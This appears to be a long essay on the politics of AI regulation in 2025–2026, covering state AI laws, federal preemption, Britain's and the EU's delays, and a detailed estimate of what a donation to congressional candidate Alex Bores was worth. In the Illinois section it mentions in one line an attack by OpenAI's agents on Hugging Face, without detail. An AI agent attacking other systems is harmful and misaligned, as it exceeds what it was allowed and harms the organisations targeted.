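Suppose voters want AI rules to be 8 out of 10 in strictness and think the present rules are at 3, so demand for stricter rules is 5. A new law that moves the rules to 6 cuts demand to 2, even though nobody has changed their mind about AI. Voters react to the policy they perceive, so a well-publicized weak law might reduce demand as much as a strong one.

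The evidence on AI is only suggestive. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed interviews with 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether people thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate, as Wlezien's model implies. But a single survey can't show whether demand falls after a law takes effect. In Britain, which passed no AI law, support for regulation rose from 62% in 2023 to 72% in 2024–25, according to a tracking survey cited in Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass*. In the United States, demand for more regulation rose during 2026 although California's law was already in force. Few Americans had probably heard of that law, and those who hadn't could not have lowered their demand in response to it.

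Two other theories explain when business wins and when it loses. Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan for *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). Managers usually got the rules they wanted while voters paid no attention, because politicians deferred to their expertise and let them help draft them. Managers lost much of that advantage once voters started paying attention.

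In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which are sudden, rare, harmful events that the public and officials learn of at almost the same time. Congress had argued over liability for oil spills for more than a decade before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, and it passed a law the next year. Birkland found that disasters did more to change policy when an organised group had proposals ready.

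| Theory | What it predicts for AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gilens and Page | Laws follow lobbies and the affluent | Voters win a strict law over united industry opposition |
| Burstein | Officials respond more as AI becomes more salient | Salience rises for years and the laws stay the same |
| Lax and Phillips | States with professional legislatures act first, but give majorities less than they want | Part-time legislatures match opinion just as well |
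| Wlezien | Demand for rules falls after visible action | Demand keeps rising after a famous law |
| Culpepper | Companies win on details that few people follow | Strict technical duties survive private negotiation |
| Birkland | A shocking event produces a law if a text is ready | A famous AI disaster changes nothing |

### California, New York and Illinois

Poll results on SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, depended on who asked. The AI Policy Institute, which wanted the bill, found about 70% of Californians in favour shortly before the veto. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, found 28%. Few voters were following the bill, so the way each poll described it probably created much of the opinion the poll measured. Newsom could believe either poll and expect little punishment whatever he decided.

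Other pressures were stronger. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He also pointed to 17 other AI bills he had just signed, on subjects such as faked images. Those laws gave the public some regulation without the part the largest companies disliked most, as Culpepper would expect.

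Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a bill by the same author on the same models. It required much less of developers than SB 1047, which would have made them able to shut a model down and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Legislators cut a requirement for outside audits before passing the bill.

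Concern about AI had grown since the veto, but two other changes explain the signature at least as well. After the veto, Newsom had asked a group of academics for advice, and the new bill followed their report. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before he signed it, so the industry was no longer united against it. Gilens and Page assumed in their index, without testing it, that a first ally shifts the balance more than later ones do. But a governor can defend a law more easily when one of the regulated companies says it can comply.

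New York's RAISE Act shows how a popular bill can lose its strongest provisions after legislators have voted for it. The version they passed in June 2025 barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. New York governors can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it afterwards, and Governor Kathy Hochul did so in December 2025, after months of industry lobbying. The agreed version dropped the ban, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and copied much of its text from California's law. It kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents and added a new state office to oversee developers.

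Public opinion may explain why Hochul signed a law at all, since vetoing a popular bill would have hurt her politically. It can't explain the size of the fines, which hardly any voters knew about. One respectable argument for the change was that companies should not have to follow different rules in each state. President Trump had also ordered federal action against state AI laws a few days earlier, which gave her another reason to choose a text that companies already accepted.

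Illinois enacted an audit law in July 2026. The law is closer to public opinion, since most voters in national polls prefer required checks to a company's own word. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face became public that same month, probably too late to influence the votes of Illinois legislators, who normally finish their session at the end of May. The news about Claude Mythos Preview that spring came early enough that it could have influenced them. Illinois may also have been imitating other states, because once two large states had made developers write safety plans, a third could require audits of those plans at little political risk.

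### Promises made before an election

Governor Greg Abbott's reversal on data centres is better evidence that politicians fear voters. In 2025 he called Texas the "epicenter of AI development". According to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026), he embraced limits on data centres before the election, then lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned for a moratorium. David Crowley, a Democrat who won the governorship of Wisconsin, at first opposed a moratorium but came to support one under pressure from his Republican opponent.

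In both cases the candidate moved towards what voters wanted while an opponent was using the issue against him. That makes the electoral explanation more convincing than it is for Hochul or Newsom. But neither man's change of position produced a law. Texas's legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so Abbott could promise restrictions in 2026 without having to negotiate a bill. Worries about water and the power grid also gave him reasons unrelated to AI.

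On 29 September 2026, five weeks before the same election, President Trump and six technology companies agreed to the White House accord, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors for advanced AI. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Voters asked to choose between required and voluntary review preferred required review by about three to one. The accord therefore addressed an issue they cared about but did not create the legal duty most of them wanted.

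Several things could have produced the accord. Incidents at AI companies had been in the news since July, and the heads of some of those companies were themselves calling for more caution. Signing a voluntary text also helps companies argue that a binding one is unnecessary. The thermostat model suggests a test of whether the accord has served that purpose. If demand for regulation falls among people who have heard of the accord but not among those who haven't, it has worked as a substitute for a law. Navigator's October survey still found strong support for more regulation, but it was taken too soon after the signing to show whether the accord would have this effect.

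### Britain's missing bill and Europe's delay

Before it won the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful AI models. More than two years later, its government had still not introduced a bill. *UK Compass* reports that in December 2025, 85% of British adults wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and only 10% preferred voluntary guidelines. People who wanted regulation were also more likely to vote and take part in politics than those who did not.

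American campaigners can blame the Senate's rules for inaction, but a British government with a large majority can pass almost any bill it wants. Ministers seem to have judged that delay would lose them few votes. They also wanted investment from AI companies and good relations with a Trump administration that disliked foreign regulation. Public distrust may have given them another reason to delay. In the same survey, 80% of people did not trust the government to control AI, so ministers could not be sure that a law would earn them much credit. The British case shows that even when a government can easily pass a law, public opinion isn't effective if few people vote on the issue.

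The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, when few voters were paying attention, and then postponed part of it as public worry grew. The duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, were due to start in August 2026. According to the National Law Review, a law that took effect in July 2026 moved them to December 2027 and August 2028. Public opinion can hardly have caused the delay, since Germans had one of the strongest preferences for safety in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment.

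Large European companies had asked for a pause, and officials worried about falling behind the United States and China. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were also late, which would have caused trouble even without lobbying. The delay did not affect the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025 and matter more for AI risk, so campaigners would be wrong to describe the whole Act as postponed.

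### Preemption, and why blocking is easier

The fight over preemption began in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the ban was in it. This is close to a pure case of quiet politics. If the Senate had moved as quickly, the industry might have won before most voters had heard of the ban.

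The ban then attracted attention. State attorneys general and Republican governors defended their states' powers, child-safety groups campaigned against the ban, and Tennessee's music industry worried that it would block a state law against imitating singers' voices. In a YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposed the ban, voters rejected it by about three to one. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

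The tally overstates the opposition. Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's chief supporter, voted to remove it after his compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee collapsed and he was certain to lose. The outcome depended on a handful of Republicans because the budget bill needed only a simple majority. Public opinion helped by making the ban awkward to defend, but governors and local industries also had their own reasons to object. A vote on an unpopular federal ban on state laws would be a weaker test of AI safety's appeal than a vote on a safety law.

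A group that loses a vote in Congress can still turn to the president, the courts and governors who have yet to sign a bill. After losing 99 to 1, supporters of preemption tried again in late 2025 but failed to add it to the annual defence bill. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told agencies to look for ways to withhold federal money from states that had them. An order of this kind can't cancel a state law by itself, but it can make a governor more cautious about signing one.

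The same facts that protected state laws make a federal safety law hard to pass. Whoever wants change has to win every step, as this invented example shows:

- A bill has to clear six steps, and has an 80% chance at each. Its overall chance is 0.8⁶, or 26%.
- Opponents concentrate on one step and cut its chance to 40%. The overall chance falls to 13%.
- To get back to 26%, supporters would have to raise the chance at each of the other five steps from 80% to about 92%.

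In practice, the steps are not independent, because a bill that wins easily in one chamber usually has a better chance in the other. Still, the arithmetic shows why a lobby can concentrate its money while a campaign for a law has to spread it.

Gilens and Page found the same pattern in practice. When 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened about 43% of the time. Even proposals with strong support from both the affluent and interest groups succeeded only 56% of the time. Lobbies mostly work to block change. Where groups took sides, a majority opposed the change in 55% of cases and favoured it in 36%.

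NDTV Profit quotes Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, as saying that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". He meant it as advice to build a broad coalition, but the national framework his group wants also needs 60 votes, unless its supporters can fit preemption into another budget bill. Residents who oppose data centres also have the advantage of trying to block something rather than pass it. They stopped eight projects and delayed nine between March and June 2025, according to research covered in WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025).

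Campaigners should therefore expect public opinion to be more useful for defending the laws of California, New York and Illinois than for passing a federal one. This supports Leicht's view that a loud public is good at stopping things. It also means the public could block a good federal law if opponents described that law as a surrender of the states' powers.

### Who decides what "regulation" means

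Even when officials respond to public concern, the public rarely specifies what the law should say. When Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to choose between regulatory plans and rate them on a seven-point scale, even the less popular options scored above the midpoint. People clearly preferred safety to innovation, but their preferences about who should regulate, and whether nationally or internationally, were only about a quarter as strong. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules. For AI at work, people in the seven countries had no clear preference between government authority and self-regulation by companies.

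A legislator can conclude from those results that voters would accept nearly any law called AI regulation, because voters who rate the second-best plan favourably have little reason to punish someone for choosing it. The experiment also described invented plans briefly, without thresholds, fines or exemptions, so it could not show whether people would care about the provisions that lobbyists fight over.

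*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) found the same vagueness in a late-2024 survey of 11,418 Americans, Germans and Italians about AI and jobs. Before answering, most respondents read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about automation and AI. In the control group, which read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

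The statements had less predictable effects on which policies people wanted. All three, including the one that promised new jobs and higher productivity, slightly raised support for constraints on technology companies, redistribution and education. The clearest difference was over a tax on robots, which people who read the pessimistic statement supported more than those who read the optimistic one. Making people more worried increased demand for political action, but gave politicians little guidance on which policies to adopt.

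Battiston and colleagues also offer a reason why parties left the issue alone. Almost 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did so on the website. Willingness to sign was about 3 percentage points lower among people who read the optimistic or balanced statement. A party that starts an argument about AI might therefore make people less willing to act. The study predates the incidents and elections of 2026, when parties did start arguing about AI, so the result may no longer hold.

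Insiders decide the details of a bill that public opinion leaves open. SB 53 applies its main duties to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Raising either threshold would exempt companies without any change that a voter would notice. Public concern can get a bill onto the agenda and make a veto politically risky. After that, a campaign needs people who can read the draft, notice if an audit requirement has been removed, and tell legislators and reporters before the vote.

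### After the November election

The Congress elected in 2024 sits until 3 January 2027, so supporters of preemption have a last chance to act while Republicans control both chambers. They could again try to attach it to a bill that has to pass. But Republicans began that Congress with 53 Senate seats, so they would need Democratic votes to reach 60, and Democrats have little reason to give up state laws weeks before taking control. Democrats might agree if the bill also contained federal safety rules that Trump would otherwise veto. That deal would suit companies that want one national standard, and members could agree to it with little public debate.

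The new Democratic majority is likely to begin with hearings on technology companies and alleged corruption, according to press reports summarised in International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. Major federal legislation may take time, according to the article, but strict liability for AI developers, which would make them pay for harm even if they had not been careless, is now a possibility. Trump can still veto bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Hearings don't need the president's agreement, and they can still matter by drawing attention to an obscure issue.

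States can move sooner. Democrats took full control of government in Wisconsin, Minnesota, Pennsylvania, Nevada and Michigan, according to the Associated Press' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*. A project that tracks opposition to data centres counted 32 of 34 winning governors as supporters of stronger regulation, and 12 of them as supporters of bans or moratoriums. Crowley is considering rules that would make developers disclose their water and energy use and protect other customers from higher bills. These plans closely follow what candidates promised, and none of those Crowley described concerns the safety of AI models.

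Companies have started to prepare for the rules. Two days after the election, OpenAI published commitments to the communities where it builds and asked officials to write "clear rules" for the industry. If the new laws resemble those commitments, Culpepper's theory will explain the result better than the exit polls do. If a state restored the duties New York dropped, despite the large developers' objections, that would be much better evidence that public concern can change the law on AI risk.

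## Estimating what a donation to a candidate is worth

Campaigners who cannot persuade sitting legislators can try to elect different ones. Someone with a few thousand dollars to give needs to know whether the money would do more in an election than elsewhere. Donors who try to work this out multiply two numbers:

Value of a gift = change in the candidate's chance of winning × value of winning

The value of winning is the difference between having this candidate in office and having whoever would otherwise hold the seat.

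The most detailed public estimate of what a donation to a candidate could do for AI risk concerns Alex Bores, the New York state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Bores announced a run for Congress in Manhattan on 20 October 2025. The same day, Eric Neyman, an AI safety researcher, published an estimate of what a donation to Bores would achieve and urged readers to give. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026, but donors can use the same method for any candidate.

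### From dollars to a chance of winning

One more vote changes who wins only if the candidate would otherwise have narrowly lost. Nobody can predict the exact margin months ahead, but a donor can estimate the chance of a narrow loss and treat every margin within that range as equally likely. If a candidate has a 1.6% chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes, then 1,000 extra votes add 1.6 percentage points to the chance of winning, and ten extra votes add 0.016 percentage points.

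The district is so Democratic that the primary winner almost certainly takes the seat, so Neyman modelled only the primary. In a rough version, he assumed that the winner's margin was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 points, which gives a 1 in 30 chance of a margin under one point. Bores had a two-thirds chance of finishing in the top two and, if he did, a one-half chance of losing. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 90 chance, or 1.1%, that Bores would lose by less than one point.

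He then ran a simulation in which vote shares varied around 35% for Micah Lasher, 25% for Bores, 15% for Erik Bottcher and 25% for everyone else. Bores lost by less than one percentage point in 1.45% of the runs. About 90,000 people usually vote in this primary, so 1,000 votes are 1.1 percentage points, and the chance of Bores losing by fewer than 1,000 votes is 1.6%.

For the cost of a vote he started from $100, a figure that political professionals use for quiet primaries. He tripled it because Manhattan campaigns are well funded and New York advertising is expensive. The rest is arithmetic:

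- At $300 each, 1,000 votes cost $300,000.
- They raise the chance of winning by 1.6 points, so one point costs $187,500.
- Money given on launch day counts 2.5 times, because campaigns publicise their first-day total and a large one attracts endorsements. One point now costs $75,000.
- A strong start might provoke Leading the Future to spend more against Bores. Taking 10% off the effect raises the cost to about $83,000, which Neyman rounded to $85,000.

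Gifts made later in 2025 got a bonus of 2 instead of 2.5, so raising Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point cost about $105,000. A $7,000 gift on launch day would have raised his chance by about 0.08 percentage points, or 1 in 1,200.

That $7,000 was the legal maximum, half for the primary and half for the general election. A campaign has to return the second half if the candidate loses the primary, but until then it counts towards the published total. Neyman gave Bores a 20% chance of winning, so by his estimate a donor had an 80% chance of getting the second $3,500 back. He argued that the second half was therefore the better one to give, because it kept over half the effect at a fifth of the expected cost.

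### From a seat in Congress to lower risk

To estimate the value of winning, Neyman multiplied four more numbers:

- 5%, the difference in the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) between a US government that decides wisely about AI and one that decides unwisely
- 10%, the share of those decisions that belongs to Congress, weighted by importance
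- 2%, the improvement in Congress's decisions on AI if Bores were a member
- 2, a doubling for what he might do outside Congress, for example as a cabinet secretary.

The product is 0.0002, so electing Bores would cut existential risk by 1 in 5,000. Multiplying this by the 1 in 1,200 from the first half of the calculation gives the effect of a $7,000 gift, which is a cut of about 1 in 6 million. Across the world's eight billion people, that is roughly 1,300 lives saved on average, at about $5 each.

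This result explains why some donors find the case for giving overwhelming. It should also make them suspicious, because this method makes almost any action with a tiny chance of preventing extinction look like a bargain. It is more useful to compare the donation with others meant to reduce the same risk. In late 2025 Neyman rated a gift to Bores about 25 times as good as one to a standard AI safety charity such as the Long-Term Future Fund, or about 10 times as good for donors who cared only about preventing AI from taking over. Much of his enthusiasm therefore came from a belief that a capable and honest politician would also help in futures where AI stays under control.

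### How much each guess matters

Turnout is the only input to the first half that anyone had measured. The last column below shows what one percentage point of win probability would cost on launch day if one input changed and the others stayed at Neyman's values. The ranges are illustrative.

| Input | Neyman's value | Basis | Range to try | Cost of one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turnout | 90,000 | Recent primaries | 45,000 to 120,000 | $42,000 to $111,000 |
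| Chance of losing by under 1,000 votes | 1.6% | Simulation using guessed vote shares | 3.2% to 0.8% | $42,000 to $167,000 |
| Cost per vote | $300 | Professionals' rule of thumb, tripled | $100 to $1,000 | $28,000 to $278,000 |
| Launch-day bonus | 2.5 | Political operatives' claims, shaded down | 4 to none | $52,000 to $208,000 |
| Deduction for provoked opposition | 10% | Guess | 0 to 50% | $75,000 to $150,000 |

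A point would cost under $8,000 if all four guesses turned out well for the donor, and $2.5 million if they all turned out badly. The errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction, but a donor can't sensibly treat the $85,000 estimate as accurate to within a factor of two.

Nobody has measured any of the four numbers in the second half. The 2% for Bores's influence on Congress is about ten times an equal share among 535 members. The doubling is also generous. Neyman gave Bores a 4% chance of a cabinet post and a 2% chance of becoming a governor. If those jobs alone accounted for the doubling, each would need to be worth about 17 careers in Congress. But Neyman also hoped that a victory would encourage other politicians to take up AI safety.

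If Bores had only an equal share of influence and the doubling were dropped, the benefit would fall to 1 in 100,000, but the donation would still appear to save a life for about $100. His exact influence therefore matters less than whether the laws he would pass make catastrophe less likely at all. If Leicht is right that a nearly correct law on the most capable models can be worse than none, electing Bores could do more harm than good, and a donation would then do more harm the more it raised his chance of winning.

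### Checks and revisions

In *Epistemic Spot Check*, Dickens (2025) rebuilt the first half of the model with ranges for most inputs. He thought the structure was reasonable and estimated a 50% chance that the true cost of a point was between $36,000 and $380,000. Neyman's equivalent range was $40,000 to $170,000 for launch day, which Dickens converted to $49,000 to $210,000 for later gifts in 2025. Cost per vote was by far the largest source of uncertainty. Dickens called the early-money bonus and the deduction for provoked opposition "completely made up".

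This checks Neyman's reasoning more than his facts, because Dickens searched for studies on cost per vote for 15 minutes and kept most of the central values. He suspected that the 10% deduction was too low. He also wrongly thought that super PACs are not allowed to advertise for or against particular candidates, so he had less reason than he supposed to discount hostile spending.

Prediction markets, where people bet on events, offer a rougher check. A month after the launch, bets on the Kalshi market implied that Bores had a 10.5% chance of winning. Dividing the $1.2 million he had raised at the start by 10.5 gives a little under $120,000 per percentage point, close to Neyman's figure for later gifts. But this assumes Bores would have had no chance without the money. His implied chance was 8% before news of the fundraising, then jumped to 44%, fell to 6% within a day and drifted up. If the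 money caused only the rise from 8% to 10.5%, each point cost $480,000. Neither figure deserves much weight, because bettors had traded only $48,000 on the question.

Neyman revised his own estimate in April 2026, two months before the primary. He now thought that a $3,500 donation would gain Bores about five votes and raise his chance of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points. That is $700 a vote and nearly $350,000 a point, four times the launch-day price. Five votes would add 0.01 points only if Bores had about a 2% chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes, so Neyman had become slightly more confident that the race would be close. The price still rose because far more money had come in than he expected, and because no further fundraising report was due before the primary, so a donation could no longer help the campaign look strong.

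Tom Smith, a volunteer for Bores, reached similar numbers just before the vote. He estimated that a $3,500 donation was worth about 25 votes on launch day and about 4 at the end of the campaign. As a check on the chance of a narrow result, he notes that about 2% of primaries for open House seats end with a margin of 100 votes or fewer. Neyman's estimate of a 1.6% chance of losing by under 1,000 votes looks low by comparison, although small margins are more common in contests with fewer voters than Manhattan's.

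### What it costs to win a vote

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, combined 49 field experiments on campaign persuasion, most of them testing visits, calls and mail. Its best estimate of the effect on whom people vote for in a general election was zero. Contact months before the election sometimes changed minds, but the change faded before people voted. If the effect really is zero, a donation of any size wins the candidate no votes when it is spent on persuasion.

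That finding applies to elections in which most people vote for their usual party. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, and voters may know little else about them. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could persuade people in primaries and in votes on ballot measures. This is the main reason to expect a donation to help someone like Bores more than a Democrat facing a Republican. For comparison, Neyman guessed that an extra vote in a close general election costs $2,500 in television advertising.

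Advertisements have small effects, but not always zero. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (2020), Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people in 59 experiments. Watching one moved a candidate's favourability by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and vote choice by about 0.7 percentage points, though the effect on vote choice could have been chance. Effects were as small during the primaries as during the general election, which counts against the idea that primary voters are easy to persuade. But most of these voters already knew Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump well, while few people outside Bores's part of Manhattan had heard of him before the race.

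John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw studied election results from 2000 to 2018 in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022). One of their methods compares neighbouring counties that receive different television stations. People on either side of such a border are much alike, but one side may see many more advertisements for a candidate. Advertising affected results at every level, but much more in races for lower offices than for president. It worked mainly by changing whom people voted for, and did little to raise turnout among a party's supporters. These findings support spending on less famous candidates, but the study covered general elections, so it doesn't show what a primary vote costs.

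The effects also fade quickly. In 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign let Alan Gerber and colleagues choose at random when and where some of its television advertisements would run. They found that the advertisements strongly affected voters' preferences, but most of the effect had gone a week later. Early advertising is therefore worth funding only if it helps the candidate in some other way, such as by attracting endorsements.

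None of this research gives a price for a vote in a House primary. Dickens found one study of congressional elections in the 1990s that put the cost of a vote at $145. Another, on campaign mail, implied one extra vote for every 12 households. At an assumed $2 per household, that would be $24 a vote, which Dickens considered implausibly low. Experiments can make a vote look almost free or impossible to buy, depending on the election and how soon researchers measure the effect. Neyman's figure of $300 lies between these extremes, but he based it on practitioners' habits, not these studies.

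Smith points to a more recent case, Iowa's 2026 Democratic Senate primary. Zach Wahls led by about 15 points before a super PAC spent about $10 million supporting Josh Turek, who won by about 25. Smith estimates that the spending shifted the margin by about 75,000 votes, at about $130 per vote, and raises this to $200 to allow for other causes. Even $200 is probably too low, because Smith had no similar race without the spending to compare with, and donors often back a candidate who is already gaining.

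### Once millions arrive

A campaign's first advertisements introduce the candidate to voters. Later ones increasingly reach people who have already heard the message or made up their minds, and opponents respond with their own advertisements. In an invented example where every doubling of a candidate's spending wins another 3,000 votes, going from $1 million to $2 million would cost about $333 per extra vote, and going from $8 million to $16 million would cost about $2,667.

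The Manhattan primary was far along that curve. It became one of the most expensive on record, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026), and former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help Lasher. Public First's network had spent roughly $12 million supporting Bores, according to NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI*. At the usual turnout of 90,000, those two sums alone would come to about $240 per voter. A $3,500 gift is about 0.03% of what Public First's network spent.

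A donation to a campaign is still worth more than the same amount spent by a super PAC. Federal law entitles candidates, but not super PACs, to a broadcaster's lowest advertising rate in the last 45 days before a primary. A campaign can also pay for staff and organise its volunteers. Smith describes how Bores's best volunteer lost an hour and a half a day because nobody had paid for a nearby parking space. He infers that later donations help a campaign almost as much as earlier ones.

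Neyman makes a good case for canvassing. The district has about a thousand blocks, and he thinks 50 people could talk to voters at once without getting in each other's way. He estimates that a good canvasser wins a third of a vote an hour and a poor one a tenth. The argument doesn't extend to advertisements, which the same voters may see dozens of times. His later figure of four votes for $3,500 comes to $875 a vote, nearly three times what he assumed at the start.

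A donor can make much more difference early in an ordinary race. Smith reports that the median candidate for an open House seat who raises a substantial amount has only 28 donors who give the maximum, so ten more would be a noticeable change. But at that stage nobody can be sure which races will be close, or which candidates will still care about AI once in office.

### What Bores's defeat reveals

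The defeat is weak evidence about whether the estimate was right. Neyman had warned donors that Bores would probably lose. Suppose a donor thought it equally likely that Bores's true chance in October was 20%, as Neyman said, or only 5%. A loss was 80% likely in the first case and 95% likely in the second, so seeing one should raise the donor's confidence in the lower figure only from 50% to 54%.

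Lasher had 39% and Bores 35% when the Associated Press called the race, according to Jewish Insider. Bores finished well above the 25% that Neyman had first expected, so those who had called him a serious candidate were right. With 90,000 voters, the gap would be about 3,600 votes. Closing it at April's price of $700 per vote would have taken $2.5 million, and the price would have kept rising. Raising $2.5 million would have taken about 720 more gifts of $3,500, so a few dozen more donors would not have changed the winner.

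Donors had to decide before they knew the margin, so the result doesn't show that giving was a mistake. Smith makes the same point about victories. If Bores had won by 4 points, the last gifts would have been just as unnecessary, but their donors would have felt vindicated.

The result also doesn't show how much each vote cost, because there was spending on both sides and nobody can observe the same primary without it. To test the figure of $300 per vote, researchers would have to vary advertising at random across parts of a district, or collect data from many primaries and compare places that had different amounts of advertising.

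The formula leaves out the effect a candidate's loss can have on other legislators. In April, Neyman thought that Leading the Future was attacking Bores mainly to frighten other legislators, and that it could take credit if he lost, even if it hadn't caused the loss. A donor who makes a risky candidate more prominent may therefore make a loss more harmful as well as a win more likely. It is uncertain whether other legislators were frightened. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported no sign in the result that future candidates would avoid supporting AI safety.

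### Choosing whom to support

If a candidate has already made sacrifices for AI safety, that is better evidence than a promise. Neyman valued Bores because he had used up favours with the Assembly's leaders to get a vote on the RAISE Act while technology companies lobbied against it. Scott Wiener's record on SB 1047 and SB 53 was comparable evidence. Answers to a questionnaire are easy to give, and a candidate who sees that AI safety donors have money has a reason to give the answers those donors want.

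A sincere candidate also has to be good at the job. Bores has a master's degree in computer science, and Neyman credited him with passing more bills in his first year than any other first-year New York legislator. In *Legislative Effectiveness in the United States Congress* (2014), Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman scored members by how far their bills advanced. Majority-party members and committee chairs scored far higher than others, and experience in a professional state legislature, such as New York's or California's, also helped.

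What a new member can do depends largely on their committee assignments. Neyman hoped that Bores would join the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, and noted that members who raise more money tend to get better assignments. The Energy and Commerce Committee, where the 2025 ban on state AI laws began, matters more for preemption, but new members seldom get a seat on it. A donor might therefore prefer a candidate for a safe seat over an equally good one in a district that changes hands every few years, because the first can stay long enough to gain seniority.

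The value of a donation depends partly on the rival's views, which donors easily forget when they admire their own candidate. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so he and Bores probably held much the same position on AI. Suppose, on an invented scale, that Bores would have been worth 10 to AI safety, Lasher 6 and an opponent of all AI rules −5. A donation that got Bores elected would gain 4 if it kept out Lasher and 15 if it kept out the opponent. Given Lasher's record, the case for backing Bores was strong only if he would have done much that a friendly colleague would not.

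Champions can do more than vote. Neyman expected Bores to improve the details of AI bills, seek money for safety research in large spending bills, and have a major bill ready if an incident or a new president made one possible. He valued the research money at about $50 million a year on average, which is consistent with a 5% chance each year of winning $1 billion. A member can negotiate one line of a budget without majority support on AI, but every other member also wants money for their own priorities. No precedent supports either the $1 billion or the 5%.

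The value of one more champion also depends on how many Congress already has. Neyman's case for donating to Bores rested partly on the chance that Bores would be the only member who put AI safety first. In October 2025, Neyman thought a donation to Wiener was about 75% as good as one to Bores, mainly because Nancy Pelosi had not yet said whether she would give up her seat. A second champion could add less than the first, because someone would already be doing the work, or more, because passing bills takes allies.

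Backing an expert candidate carries a risk for donors who want to halt advanced AI. Bores has argued that favouring safety is the way to favour innovation. A member with settled views might resist a ban longer than an ordinary Democrat who would follow the party if opinion changed. Outside support can also be a liability. In a June debate, Lasher suggested that Bores would be beholden to the technology figures backing him (Fortune, 2026).

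### Giving to members already in office

A small donation to a sitting member of Congress rarely changes who holds the seat, because most members will win again anyway, but it may buy the donor attention. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with an advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet its local members. All the prospective attendees were campaign donors, but the group revealed this only to a randomly chosen set of offices and described the attendees to the others only as constituents.

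Offices that knew they were dealing with donors offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff 12.5% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the others. Only about a dozen offices made such an offer, so the exact ratio is uncertain. But because of the random assignment, the difference can't be explained by donors being better connected.

By these figures, ten requests from known donors would produce about one more senior meeting than ten from constituents. The experiment did not test whether anyone voted differently afterwards. ControlAI got its meetings with British politicians by sending cold emails, without giving them money. An American campaigner could try cold emails before paying for access, particularly with members whose staff already worry about AI.

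Neyman ranked donations that build relationships with sitting members second among political gifts, but thought giving to Bores was about two to three times as good. He rated giving to the other candidates two to ten times less valuable than giving to Bores. Gifts to sitting members are less likely to disappoint a donor, since the member will almost certainly still be in office next year, but both kinds of gift become public and can hurt a donor's career in government. AI companies can also buy access to every member of a committee at once. A small donor has a better chance of standing out in the first week of an open primary, before anyone else has decided that the race matters.

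## What outside spending achieved in the 2026 elections

The two groups that spent the most on AI in the 2026 elections were Leading the Future, which wanted lighter rules, and Public First, which wanted stricter ones. By the highest counts they spent at least $117 million between them, but there is little evidence that they changed who won. Leading the Future's best-known victory was the defeat of a candidate who supported an AI law, but the person elected to Congress instead supported the same law. The group also lost the November race on which it spent the most. The spending may still have deterred legislators who watched these races from writing AI laws.

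### The method borrowed from crypto

Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that Leading the Future copied, built a very large fund, punished opponents and rewarded allies in both parties. It chose prominent targets so that other politicians would notice, and it advertised on whatever subject moved voters, even when the subject was unrelated to crypto.

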